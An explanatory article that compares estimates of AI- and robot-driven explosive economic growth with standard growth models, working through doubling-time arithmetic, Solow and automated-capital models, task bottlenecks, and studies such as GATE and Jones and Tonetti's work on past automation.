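# How fast could AI and robots transform the economy? Fast-growth estimates compared with standard growth models

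## What would growth over years rather than decades mean?

Economic growth is the rate at which an economy's output rises. Output is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything the economy produces for final use in a year, and growth figures are adjusted for inflation. In the richest countries, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, doubling roughly every 35 years. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence combined with robots could cut the doubling time to a year or two. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated from US government industry accounts that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. A month later, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answered "probably not" and suggested 4 to 5 percent a year as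 a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which they would already call a massive effect.

The two sides agree on more than these figures suggest. Moll and Imas, both economists, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, and they grant that standard growth theory allows an economy to double every year. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does not know when his scenario might begin. His number is conditional on full automation, meaning that machines can do every mental and physical task that production needs at a competitive cost. Moll and Imas's number applies to a specific period of years. Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing growth after full automation, whenever that happens, with growth over a set period.

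### Growth arithmetic

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g) times as large after one year and (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting that last expression equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
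| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times |

People tend to get the last column wrong. Moll and Imas advise starting from it by deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working back to the growth rate. Incomes double in that time with growth of only 4.7 percent a year, though a doubling sounds like a bold forecast. A tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace makes the economy a hundred times its original size. A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten.

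Forecasts cover most of this range. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts two of them. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch AI has suggested growth of more than 20 percent a year once certain preconditions hold. Researchers usually call growth "explosive" when it reaches 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern norm for the world economy.

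Some of the fastest estimates are given as continuous rates, which are lower than the annual growth they produce. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical work behind Binder's estimate, gives a continuous rate of 0.59 a year for an automated economy that reinvests everything it makes and runs its plants as intensively as in a national emergency. Growth compounds throughout the year, with machines built in January already adding to output in February, so after a year output has multiplied by e^0.59, or about 1.8. That is growth of about 80 percent a year, with a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. In one illustrative case where people consume part of the output, the rate falls to 0.32 and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years. That is still growth of 38 percent a year, above the threshold for explosive growth. At ordinary growth rates the difference is negligible, since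 a continuous rate of 0.02 is 2.02 percent a year.

### The historical record

For most of history the world economy barely grew. *Eureka all day long* (The Economist, 2025) puts average growth in world output before 1700 at 0.1 percent a year, enough to double output about every 700 years. Growth rose to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth. These figures measure total output, so they include population growth. The early figures are reconstructions, and the averages hide local exceptions. The Maddison Project, a database of long-run incomes, now covers 13 countries before the Industrial Revolution, and the University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project new 2023 update illuminates origins of modern economic growth* (2024) reports pockets of growth in that period.

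Growth in the richest and most technically advanced countries has been steady since the late nineteenth century. US income per person has followed a 2 percent growth trend since 1870, with the Great Depression as the one big departure. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth per person in these frontier countries has never exceeded 3 percent a year. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived during this period without visibly changing the trend. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that it may have taken all these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. On that reading, AI could be the next invention that helps maintain that rate.

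Over the longer record, however, growth has sped up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a series in which the growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second took five hundred. A simple curve fitted to the data (a power law) has output going to infinity by 2047. The curve shows how unusual the recent period of steady growth is, though it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly" for this reason. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who ask whether AI could speed up growth tenfold, treat the Industrial Revolution as the precedent.

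Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long record as the horizon lengthens. That seems about right, though each record has a weakness that more data would not fix. The recent record, 150 years of steady growth, shows what happens when new technology makes workers more productive but production still needs them. It contains no case of a technology that made workers unnecessary. The long record contains large accelerations, but very few, and they unfolded over centuries.

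Individual countries have grown much faster than the richest economies. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth has occurred many times during "catch-up", when a poor country closes the gap with rich ones. Such a country can import machines and methods that already exist, and it can move farm workers into factories. These episodes prove that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough to grow 10 percent in a year, but not that a frontier country, with nobody ahead to copy, could do the same. Davidson concedes that growth of 30 percent a year has no precedent.

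### Why more machines have not been enough

Economists explain growth with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The two main inputs are capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure, computers and robots used to produce other things) and labour, the work that people do. A common version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, about one third today. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). It covers whatever part of output the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, and economists usually read a rise in it as better technology and organisation. Nobody observes TFP directly. Statisticians work out how much growth the extra capital and labour should have produced, and TFP growth is the remainder.

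A bakery with four ovens and four bakers makes 400 loaves a day. If better scheduling lets the same ovens and bakers make 440 loaves, TFP has risen by 10 percent. Suppose instead that the owner buys four more ovens and hires nobody. With α at one third, doubling capital multiplies output by the cube root of 2, so the bakery makes about 504 loaves, 104 more than before. Another four ovens add only 73 loaves, and four more after that add 58, because the same four bakers have more ovens to run and each oven sits unused for more of the day. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that more of one input adds less and less output when the other inputs are held fixed.

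Doubling both the ovens and the bakers would have doubled the loaves. But a national economy can't use its profits to buy more people the way a bakery can buy more ovens. So in the models behind most long-range forecasts, as Davidson describes them, investment alone cannot sustain growth, and income per person rises in the long run only as fast as technology improves.

Under full automation, the only change to this example is that the owner can buy a robot that bakes as well as a person. Bakers then become another kind of capital, so reinvested profits can double everything at once, provided that supplies of flour, electricity and floor space keep up. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the whole subject as depending on whether, and when, AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

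### GDP, physical output and AI capability

People on both sides of this argument use "growth" for different measures. Binder measures physical output, such as tons of steel, kilowatt-hours and machines. He doesn't convert it into GDP, because GDP adds up different goods by their prices, and those prices would change drastically in an economy where machines build machines.

Output of steel and machinery could double every year without GDP doubling too. Suppose that people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on haircuts. If factories double their output and the number of haircuts stays the same, industry grows by 100 percent, but GDP, at the old prices, grows by 50 percent. If manufactured goods then become so cheap that they make up only a fifth of spending, the next doubling of factory output adds only about 20 percent to GDP. In practice, the size of the gap would depend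 on what people and firms choose to buy. New robots and factories count towards GDP as investment, so if an economy put its output into them, much of its expansion would appear in the official figures.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom. The boom is among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history, yet by itself it has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment goes on imports and GDP counts only domestic production. Furman notes that this is one model's result, and it excludes any gains in productivity. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that national accounts may overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include the huge capital outlays, and understate its wider effects on productivity.

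Growth in AI capability, meaning what the systems can do, is also different from growth in GDP. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive as a result. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they still expect single-digit economic growth. Estimating GDP from capability requires a model of how much work AI takes over and what that work is worth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the years to 2030. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, a rate that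 would double GDP in about five years. The extreme scenario assumes a very large advance in capability, but one that still falls well short of full automation.

### Three clocks

A statement such as "AI will double the economy every year" also runs together three separate stretches of time.

One delay is the wait until AI is capable enough. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, might arrive in 2030 or in 2050, and Binder says no one knows which. Automating physical work may take longer. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that it will follow the automation of cognitive work, because physical tasks are more varied, data on how people do them are expensive to collect, and real-world obstacles slow progress. Binder thinks an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which would make this extra delay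 short.

In the changeover that follows, an economy that can newly automate everything still has its old factories, and most of them make the wrong things for rapid expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this stage and finds that output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while energy output grows much more slowly. The paper treats energy output as its best single proxy for the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. By that measure, the first doubling takes about four years from full automation, and the next takes about half as long. Growth settles near one doubling a year only after that, once the economy has been rebuilt for growth.

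The order matters when testing these claims against actual dates. If growth stayed at 2 percent until full automation arrived in 2036, and the economy then followed the path of energy output in that model, it would be about three and a half times its 2026 size by 2041. Growth would average less than 9 percent a year over those 15 years, even though it would exceed 40 percent in the final year.

If full automation comes in 2045 instead, Moll and Imas can be right about their 10 to 15 years without changing Binder's calculation. The two positions conflict only if full automation arrives before about 2040, and then mostly over the changeover. Binder calls a few years of delay in adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about AGI's date. Moll and Imas, borrowing Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". Binder's attitude is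 reasonable enough for a question about the century, but a delay of a few years could largely determine the answer to a question about the 2030s.

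## Do standard growth models rule out very fast growth?

Standard growth models do not rule out very fast growth. In these models, investment alone cannot sustain growth while production needs workers, but it can do so indefinitely if machines can do all the work. The speed then depends on how much of their output people reinvest and how much machinery it takes to produce that output.

### When production needs workers

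The Solow model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, adds one rule to the production function in the previous section:

change in K = sY − δK

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The model takes saving, depreciation and population growth as given, which *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes as its main limitation.

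Imagine an economy with 300 units of capital and an output of 100 units a year, a capital-output ratio of 3. People save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the workforce and technology stay the same. Investment is then 20 units and depreciation is 15, so capital grows by 5 units, or 1.7 percent. With capital's share at one third, as in the bakery, doubling the machines would raise output by only 26 percent but double the number of machines wearing out. Depreciation therefore catches up with investment when the capital-output ratio reaches 4 (s divided by δ), and by then output has risen by a total of 15 percent.

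Saving more delays the halt but doesn't prevent it. If people in this economy saved everything they produced, capital would grow by 28 percent in the first year, but it would eventually stop growing, with output about 2.6 times its starting level. Long-run growth therefore has to come from technology. If TFP rises by one and a third percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year in the long run, because better technology raises output directly and makes further investment worthwhile.

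### When machines do all the work

Under full automation, the machines that replace workers count as capital, so labour drops out of the production function, which becomes

Y = AK

A now stands for the yearly output of one unit of capital, or one third in the example. Putting this into the rule for capital and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sA − δ

With saving of 20 percent, the automated economy grows at 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year. Capital in the Solow example grew at the same rate in the first year, but its growth then slowed, while growth in the automated economy continues at that rate. At 100 percent saving, the automated economy passes 2.6 times its starting output within four years and keeps growing.

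| Capital needed per unit of yearly output | Saving 20% | Saving 50% | Saving 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1.7% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| 2 units | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| 1 unit | 15% | 45% | 95% |

The top left figure is lower than the world economy's growth today. Full automation removes diminishing returns but does not by itself make growth fast. At a capital-output ratio of 3, even an economy that consumed nothing would fall just short of explosive growth. Doubling about once a year, as in Binder's estimate, requires both very high saving and much less capital per unit of output than economies now use.

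Saving is the easier of the two to bound. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a simulation by Epoch AI, puts gross saving worldwide at about 27 percent of output, which would give 4 percent growth in the top row. Automation could raise or lower saving. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages, so moving income from workers to owners should raise saving. If retired people own most of the capital and are spending it down, saving could fall instead.

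The amount of capital needed is much less certain, and a calculation from 2023 shows how much depends on it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, found that growth could exceed 30 percent a year with saving of only 20 percent and no improvement in technology at all. They assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which they took to perform 10^15 operations a second. At the chip prices of the time, hardware and electricity for one AI worker would then cost about $15,000. Their condition for explosive growth is

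cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

which a saving rate of 20 percent just satisfies.

The result comes from how little capital this economy uses per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a production function in which labour has a 70 percent share, so growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers and 30 percent into everything else. Each $15,000 worker then has only about $6,400 of buildings and equipment, which might be enough for an AI programmer but not for a worker in a steelworks. By their figures, the United States has about $424,000 of capital per worker ($70 trillion for 165 million workers). The $15,000 also leaves out the cost of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing around $100,000, and adding one to each worker raises the required saving rate in their formula from 20 percent to about 83 percent. They expect both robots and computing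 to become much cheaper, which would lower the required rate again. The calculation supports fast growth in an economy of cheap, lightly equipped AI workers much more strongly than in one that has to build factories.

### Automating production, research or both

Capital can drive growth even if machines replace people imperfectly. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between capital and labour is below one, a shortage of either limits output, however much there is of the other. If it is above one, enough capital can make up for any shortage of labour. Trammell and Korinek report that this elasticity is at most one today. In their survey of growth models, they work out what would happen if AI raised it above one in production, in research and development, or in both.

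Automating production alone is enough to speed up growth in nearly all of these models. If technology also keeps improving, A rises and so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. But these results describe the long run, and growth that eventually rises without limit can still be unremarkable for the first few decades. If A in the example above begins at one third and improves by one and a third percent a year while people save 20 percent, growth starts at 3 percent and takes about half a century to approach 10 percent.

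Land and natural resources limit this acceleration, but the limit is high. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. Suppose their share stays at 5 percent and capital, which now includes robots, receives the other 95 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that long-run growth would then equal TFP growth divided by the resource share. TFP growth of one and a third percent, which produces 2 percent growth in the ordinary Solow model, would produce about 27 percent. A resource with no substitute would limit growth more tightly, and its share of income would rise as it became scarce.

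Growth also depends on which goods the machines can make. If robots can build more robots and factories but people still have to provide much of what consumers buy, capital can grow far faster than consumption. In one case in the survey, the growth rate of consumption equals the growth rate of capital multiplied by capital's share in making consumer goods. With a share of one third, capital growth of 30 percent a year would raise consumption by 10 percent a year. If labour is harder to replace than in that case, consumption grows only as fast as technology makes the remaining workers more productive.

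Automating research alone gives a much less certain result. Most economists who study the question use semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology comes from research effort and each further advance takes more effort than the last. Machines could supply that effort, but if production still needed workers, the economy could not build research machines at an ever-increasing rate. On a leading estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year. Before settling at that rate, technology would advance faster for a while as much more computing capacity went into research, perhaps for long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else. If automated researchers ran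 into diminishing returns more slowly than human ones do, automating research alone could produce explosive growth.

When both production and research are automated, better technology raises output, the extra output buys more machines, and the machines do more research. In semi-endogenous models where production has become Y = AK, this loop makes growth accelerate no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the equations, output reaches infinity at a finite date. That is impossible, so the equations must stop applying before then, but they can't be used to tell when. Trammell and Korinek add that if natural resources eventually held back production more strongly, growth could slow again, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

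A newer model supports the view that explosive growth comes from accumulation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that AI learns each task from data that economic activity produces as a by-product. When they hold the amount of capital fixed, automation can be rapid at first but always slows, leaving a long tail of tasks that people still do because using machines for them is not worth the cost. When they let the economy invest in more capital, the same process leads to explosive growth, even with sharply diminishing returns to data.

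### The argument from history

The case for explosive growth also draws on history, because a model can allow such growth even if it never happens. Davidson argued in 2021 that growth used to accelerate because more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth settled at a steady rate. On this account, AI would restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to make more AI workers.

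The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites economist Michael Kremer's study of five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory implies. But five cases are few, and the regions differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals available for farming. A model of steadily accelerating growth also fits the Industrial Revolution badly, because growth rose faster during that period than the model allows. Most papers on very long-run growth treat the period as a single shift from one pattern of growth to another, which is weaker evidence than steady acceleration would be that growth will speed up again.

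Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. The first number now looks low. Trammell and Korinek cite a median forecast of 2033 for AGI from the prediction platform Metaculus, although Davidson's scenario also requires capable robots. The second number is his judgement about economics, and with it he still allows a large chance that growth stays below 30 percent even when machines can do any job.

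Benjamin Jones thought 30 percent growth very unlikely in his review of Davidson's work, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* Jones, an economist who has co-written a leading paper on AI and growth, objected to the claim that another tenfold rise in growth is plausible because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent. That ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, and nobody has seen it rise by 30 points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. Jones's criticism of the ratio seems right, and Davidson largely accepted it. This leaves the weaker claim that growth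 far outside past experience can't be ruled out for that reason alone.

Jones also noted that 30 percent growth over 25 years would make people about 700 times richer (he rounds this to 1,000), while Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. Growth like that could not come from making more of the same things. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town sooner and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires inventing and testing a new kind of vehicle, then building infrastructure for it, despite opposition from owners and operators of the old kind.

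This is a gap in the Y = AK argument, in which doubling the number of machines always doubles the value of what they produce. Davidson answered that the economy could grow a great deal without new products. Average world output was about $10,000 per person, and some people consume more than $1 million a year, so giving everyone that standard of living would multiply output a hundredfold. Jones replied that this is catch-up growth, and that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which AI might not fix. Their views were closer by the end of the exchange. Jones agreed that 30 percent growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. A decade at 30 percent would still make the economy almost 14 times larger.

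Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They judged each objection, including regulation, slow automation and shortages of land or energy, unlikely to be decisive, but warned that some of the objections could be right at the same time. They also cautioned against much confidence in their own estimate, since it relies on models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The same caution applies to confident predictions of ordinary growth after full automation, because those predictions also rely on a model.

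### Growth on the way to full automation

Most of the practical interest is in the years before the economy reaches the Y = AK end point, and Epoch AI built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to simulate them. The model has three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips and research increases effective computing power, meaning physical computing adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, more computing power lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, with more "digital workers" on each. The third combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. As automation spreads, labour becomes something the economy can build, and growth gradually moves towards the Y = AK pattern.

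*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the GATE model, on its default settings, produces growth of 23 percent in 2027. Growth in the model can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks, even though GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. But these growth rates depend on how quickly tasks are automated. On the default settings, unlimited AI labour in 30 percent of tasks would raise output by roughly 80 percent if the capital stock did not change. That is growth of about 16 percent a year if spread over four years, or 3 percent a year over 20 years.

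Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call the default path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tested the model with three sources of friction:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is an even chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

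With all three included, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is 12 percent, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is possible under a wider range of conditions than they had expected, and that it is a mistake to be nearly certain either way.

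These tests change several settings but not the model's structure. In *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, Epoch AI acknowledges that software in the model can replace people in every task, including physical ones, without robots or other equipment. This makes growth too fast, while leaving out improvements in technology other than AI makes it too slow. In his review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the model's assumptions about adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, controversial. These costs are mild for ordinary capital. By the formula in the *GATE* paper, an economy that put half its output into buildings and machines would lose only about 5 percent of that investment to them.

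The largest problem is investment. GATE calculates what a single planner, looking after everyone's welfare and knowing how AI will develop, would choose to do, rather than simulating the separate decisions of firms and investors. For 2025 the planner chose to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with one of the largest commitments at the time, $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Adding the first two frictions lowers the planner's spending only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but admit that they cannot fully explain the difference. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and the 23 percent figure for 2027 depended on 2025 spending far above the actual level.

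## How much can the tasks machines cannot do hold output back?

Tasks that machines cannot do could keep growth close to its ordinary rate for decades if machines take over the remaining human work as slowly as they have since 1950. If machines took it over about ten times as fast, the same equations would produce explosive growth. Both sides accept that these bottlenecks exist and disagree mostly about how fast automation removes them.

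Economists call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it and it improves slowly. Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made a similar argument about AI, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. They drew on William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of services that are hard to make more productive to take up a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper.

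### What free tasks are worth

Suppose half the workers in a cake shop bake and the other half decorate, and every cake needs both steps. A machine then takes over the baking and can bake any number of cakes. If the former bakers can decorate, the shop makes twice as many cakes, but better baking machines add nothing after that. If they cannot decorate, the shop makes no more cakes than before.

A task-based production function applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. If X_i is the amount done of task i, and all tasks are equally important, output is

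Y = (average of X_i^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The cake shop has a σ of zero, because no amount of baking makes up for missing decoration. If σ is between zero and one, more of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, but the economy still needs every task.

To find the gain from free tasks, start with L workers on each task, which makes output equal to L. Now let machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below one, so an unlimited X_i contributes zero to the average, and those tasks stop limiting output. The workers spread out over the remaining tasks, which each get L/(1−s) of them. Output becomes

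Y = ((1−s) × (L/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Freed workers moving to other tasks contribute a factor of 1/(1−s) to this gain. If they cannot move, the gain is only (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 95% free, workers stay | 95% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 2 times | 1 times | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
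| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Sceptics can point to the left side of the table, where unlimited free machines in half of all tasks only double output, and only once, if no task can stand in for another (σ = 0). Spread over 20 years, that doubling is growth of 3.5 percent a year. Optimists can point to the right side, where unlimited free machines in 95 percent of tasks multiply output by 20 even with σ at zero. If that took ten years, growth would average 35 percent a year.

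Erdil and Besiroglu list a brief period of rapid automation as one of three main drivers of explosive growth. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, credits Erdil with the point that automating any substantial fraction of tasks would greatly boost growth. Under the formula, this holds only if automation is quick or the fraction is very large. The essay also allows for a case the formula leaves out, in which AI can do most tasks but costs so much to build, and improves so slowly, that growth hardly accelerates. Its author considers this very unlikely given the pace of AI progress.

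### How easily one task can replace another

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the most detailed attempt to quantify weak links, sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. This value is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of those studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because the studies also include the substitution that occurs when firms respond to high wages by automating a task.

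Computers provide a second kind of evidence. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, an input that becomes much more abundant should earn a smaller share of income. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

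The falling share is good evidence about machines that keep doing the same tasks, but much weaker evidence about machines that move into new ones. AI has also begun to take over some of the decision-making. Binder notes that AI systems now produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics.

When σ is low, even spectacular automation can have a small effect on output. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. They also calculated that unlimited automation of all cognitive work would raise GDP by just under 20 percent, assuming that such work earns half of labour's income and so accounts for a third of GDP. Conversable Economist reports that the published version of Jones's essay has cognitive labour as 50 percent of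 all inputs and a gain of 19 percent, which matches the formula if σ is 0.2.

In all these examples, the freed workers produce nothing else. If the cognitive workers in the one-third case instead moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, GDP would rise by about 48 percent, with σ still at 0.3. If investment then doubled the machines used in the rest of the economy, GDP would reach about 2.4 times its starting level. The small figures therefore apply to the period before people have changed jobs and firms have built new equipment, which could last years but not indefinitely.

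### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past US growth came from automation. They used official accounts of output, capital and labour for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, along with separate figures for farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. This gives an equation for TFP growth:

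TFP growth = human improvement + other sources + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The accounts do not show how fast people and machines improve at individual tasks. To work that out, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks from people, which they estimated with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential to an industry in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate what fraction of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. By this estimate, the automated share of tasks in the private business sector rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

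They also assumed that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years but did not prepare people for long calculations. Calculation therefore required a great deal of human labour, and machines took it over early.

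The part of productivity growth that works like having more workers came to 2.3 percent a year. As machines took over tasks, the same workforce concentrated on fewer of them, which accounts for 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. That leaves roughly nothing for people getting better at their tasks or for any other source. To explain total TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

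Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but slow human progress on the other two thirds would have limited output. One weakness is the assumption that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to use them on.

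The ChatGPT estimate is a larger weakness. If the true automation rate was half the measured one, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and the accounts no longer show that automation mattered much. The choice of σ has a smaller effect, since the lost growth is still at least 57 percent when σ is 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT their own "weak link", and essentially all TFP growth was lost. Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. It is plausible on other grounds that automation contributed a lot, but the 87 percent figure is not settled.

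### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines much more than people. Machines take over tasks in research as well as production, so the feedback between output and research described in the previous section speeds up growth, while the remaining human tasks hold it back.

One simulation continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. In the March 2026 version, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth then passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite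 around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. As with the models in the previous section, an infinite result means that the equations no longer apply.

The estimates have changed with each version. In January, the 2060 gain from continuing past patterns was 19 percent. The latest figures are in Jones's May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The slow simulation is almost the same as in March, with a gain of 15 percent, but growth in the fast one reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discussed the paper in July, also gives 13 percent and reports that σ is now 0.2.

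The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so the economy was not on this path at the start. The simulation's timespan is therefore more useful than its dates. The explosion comes about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve like computers. If that began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

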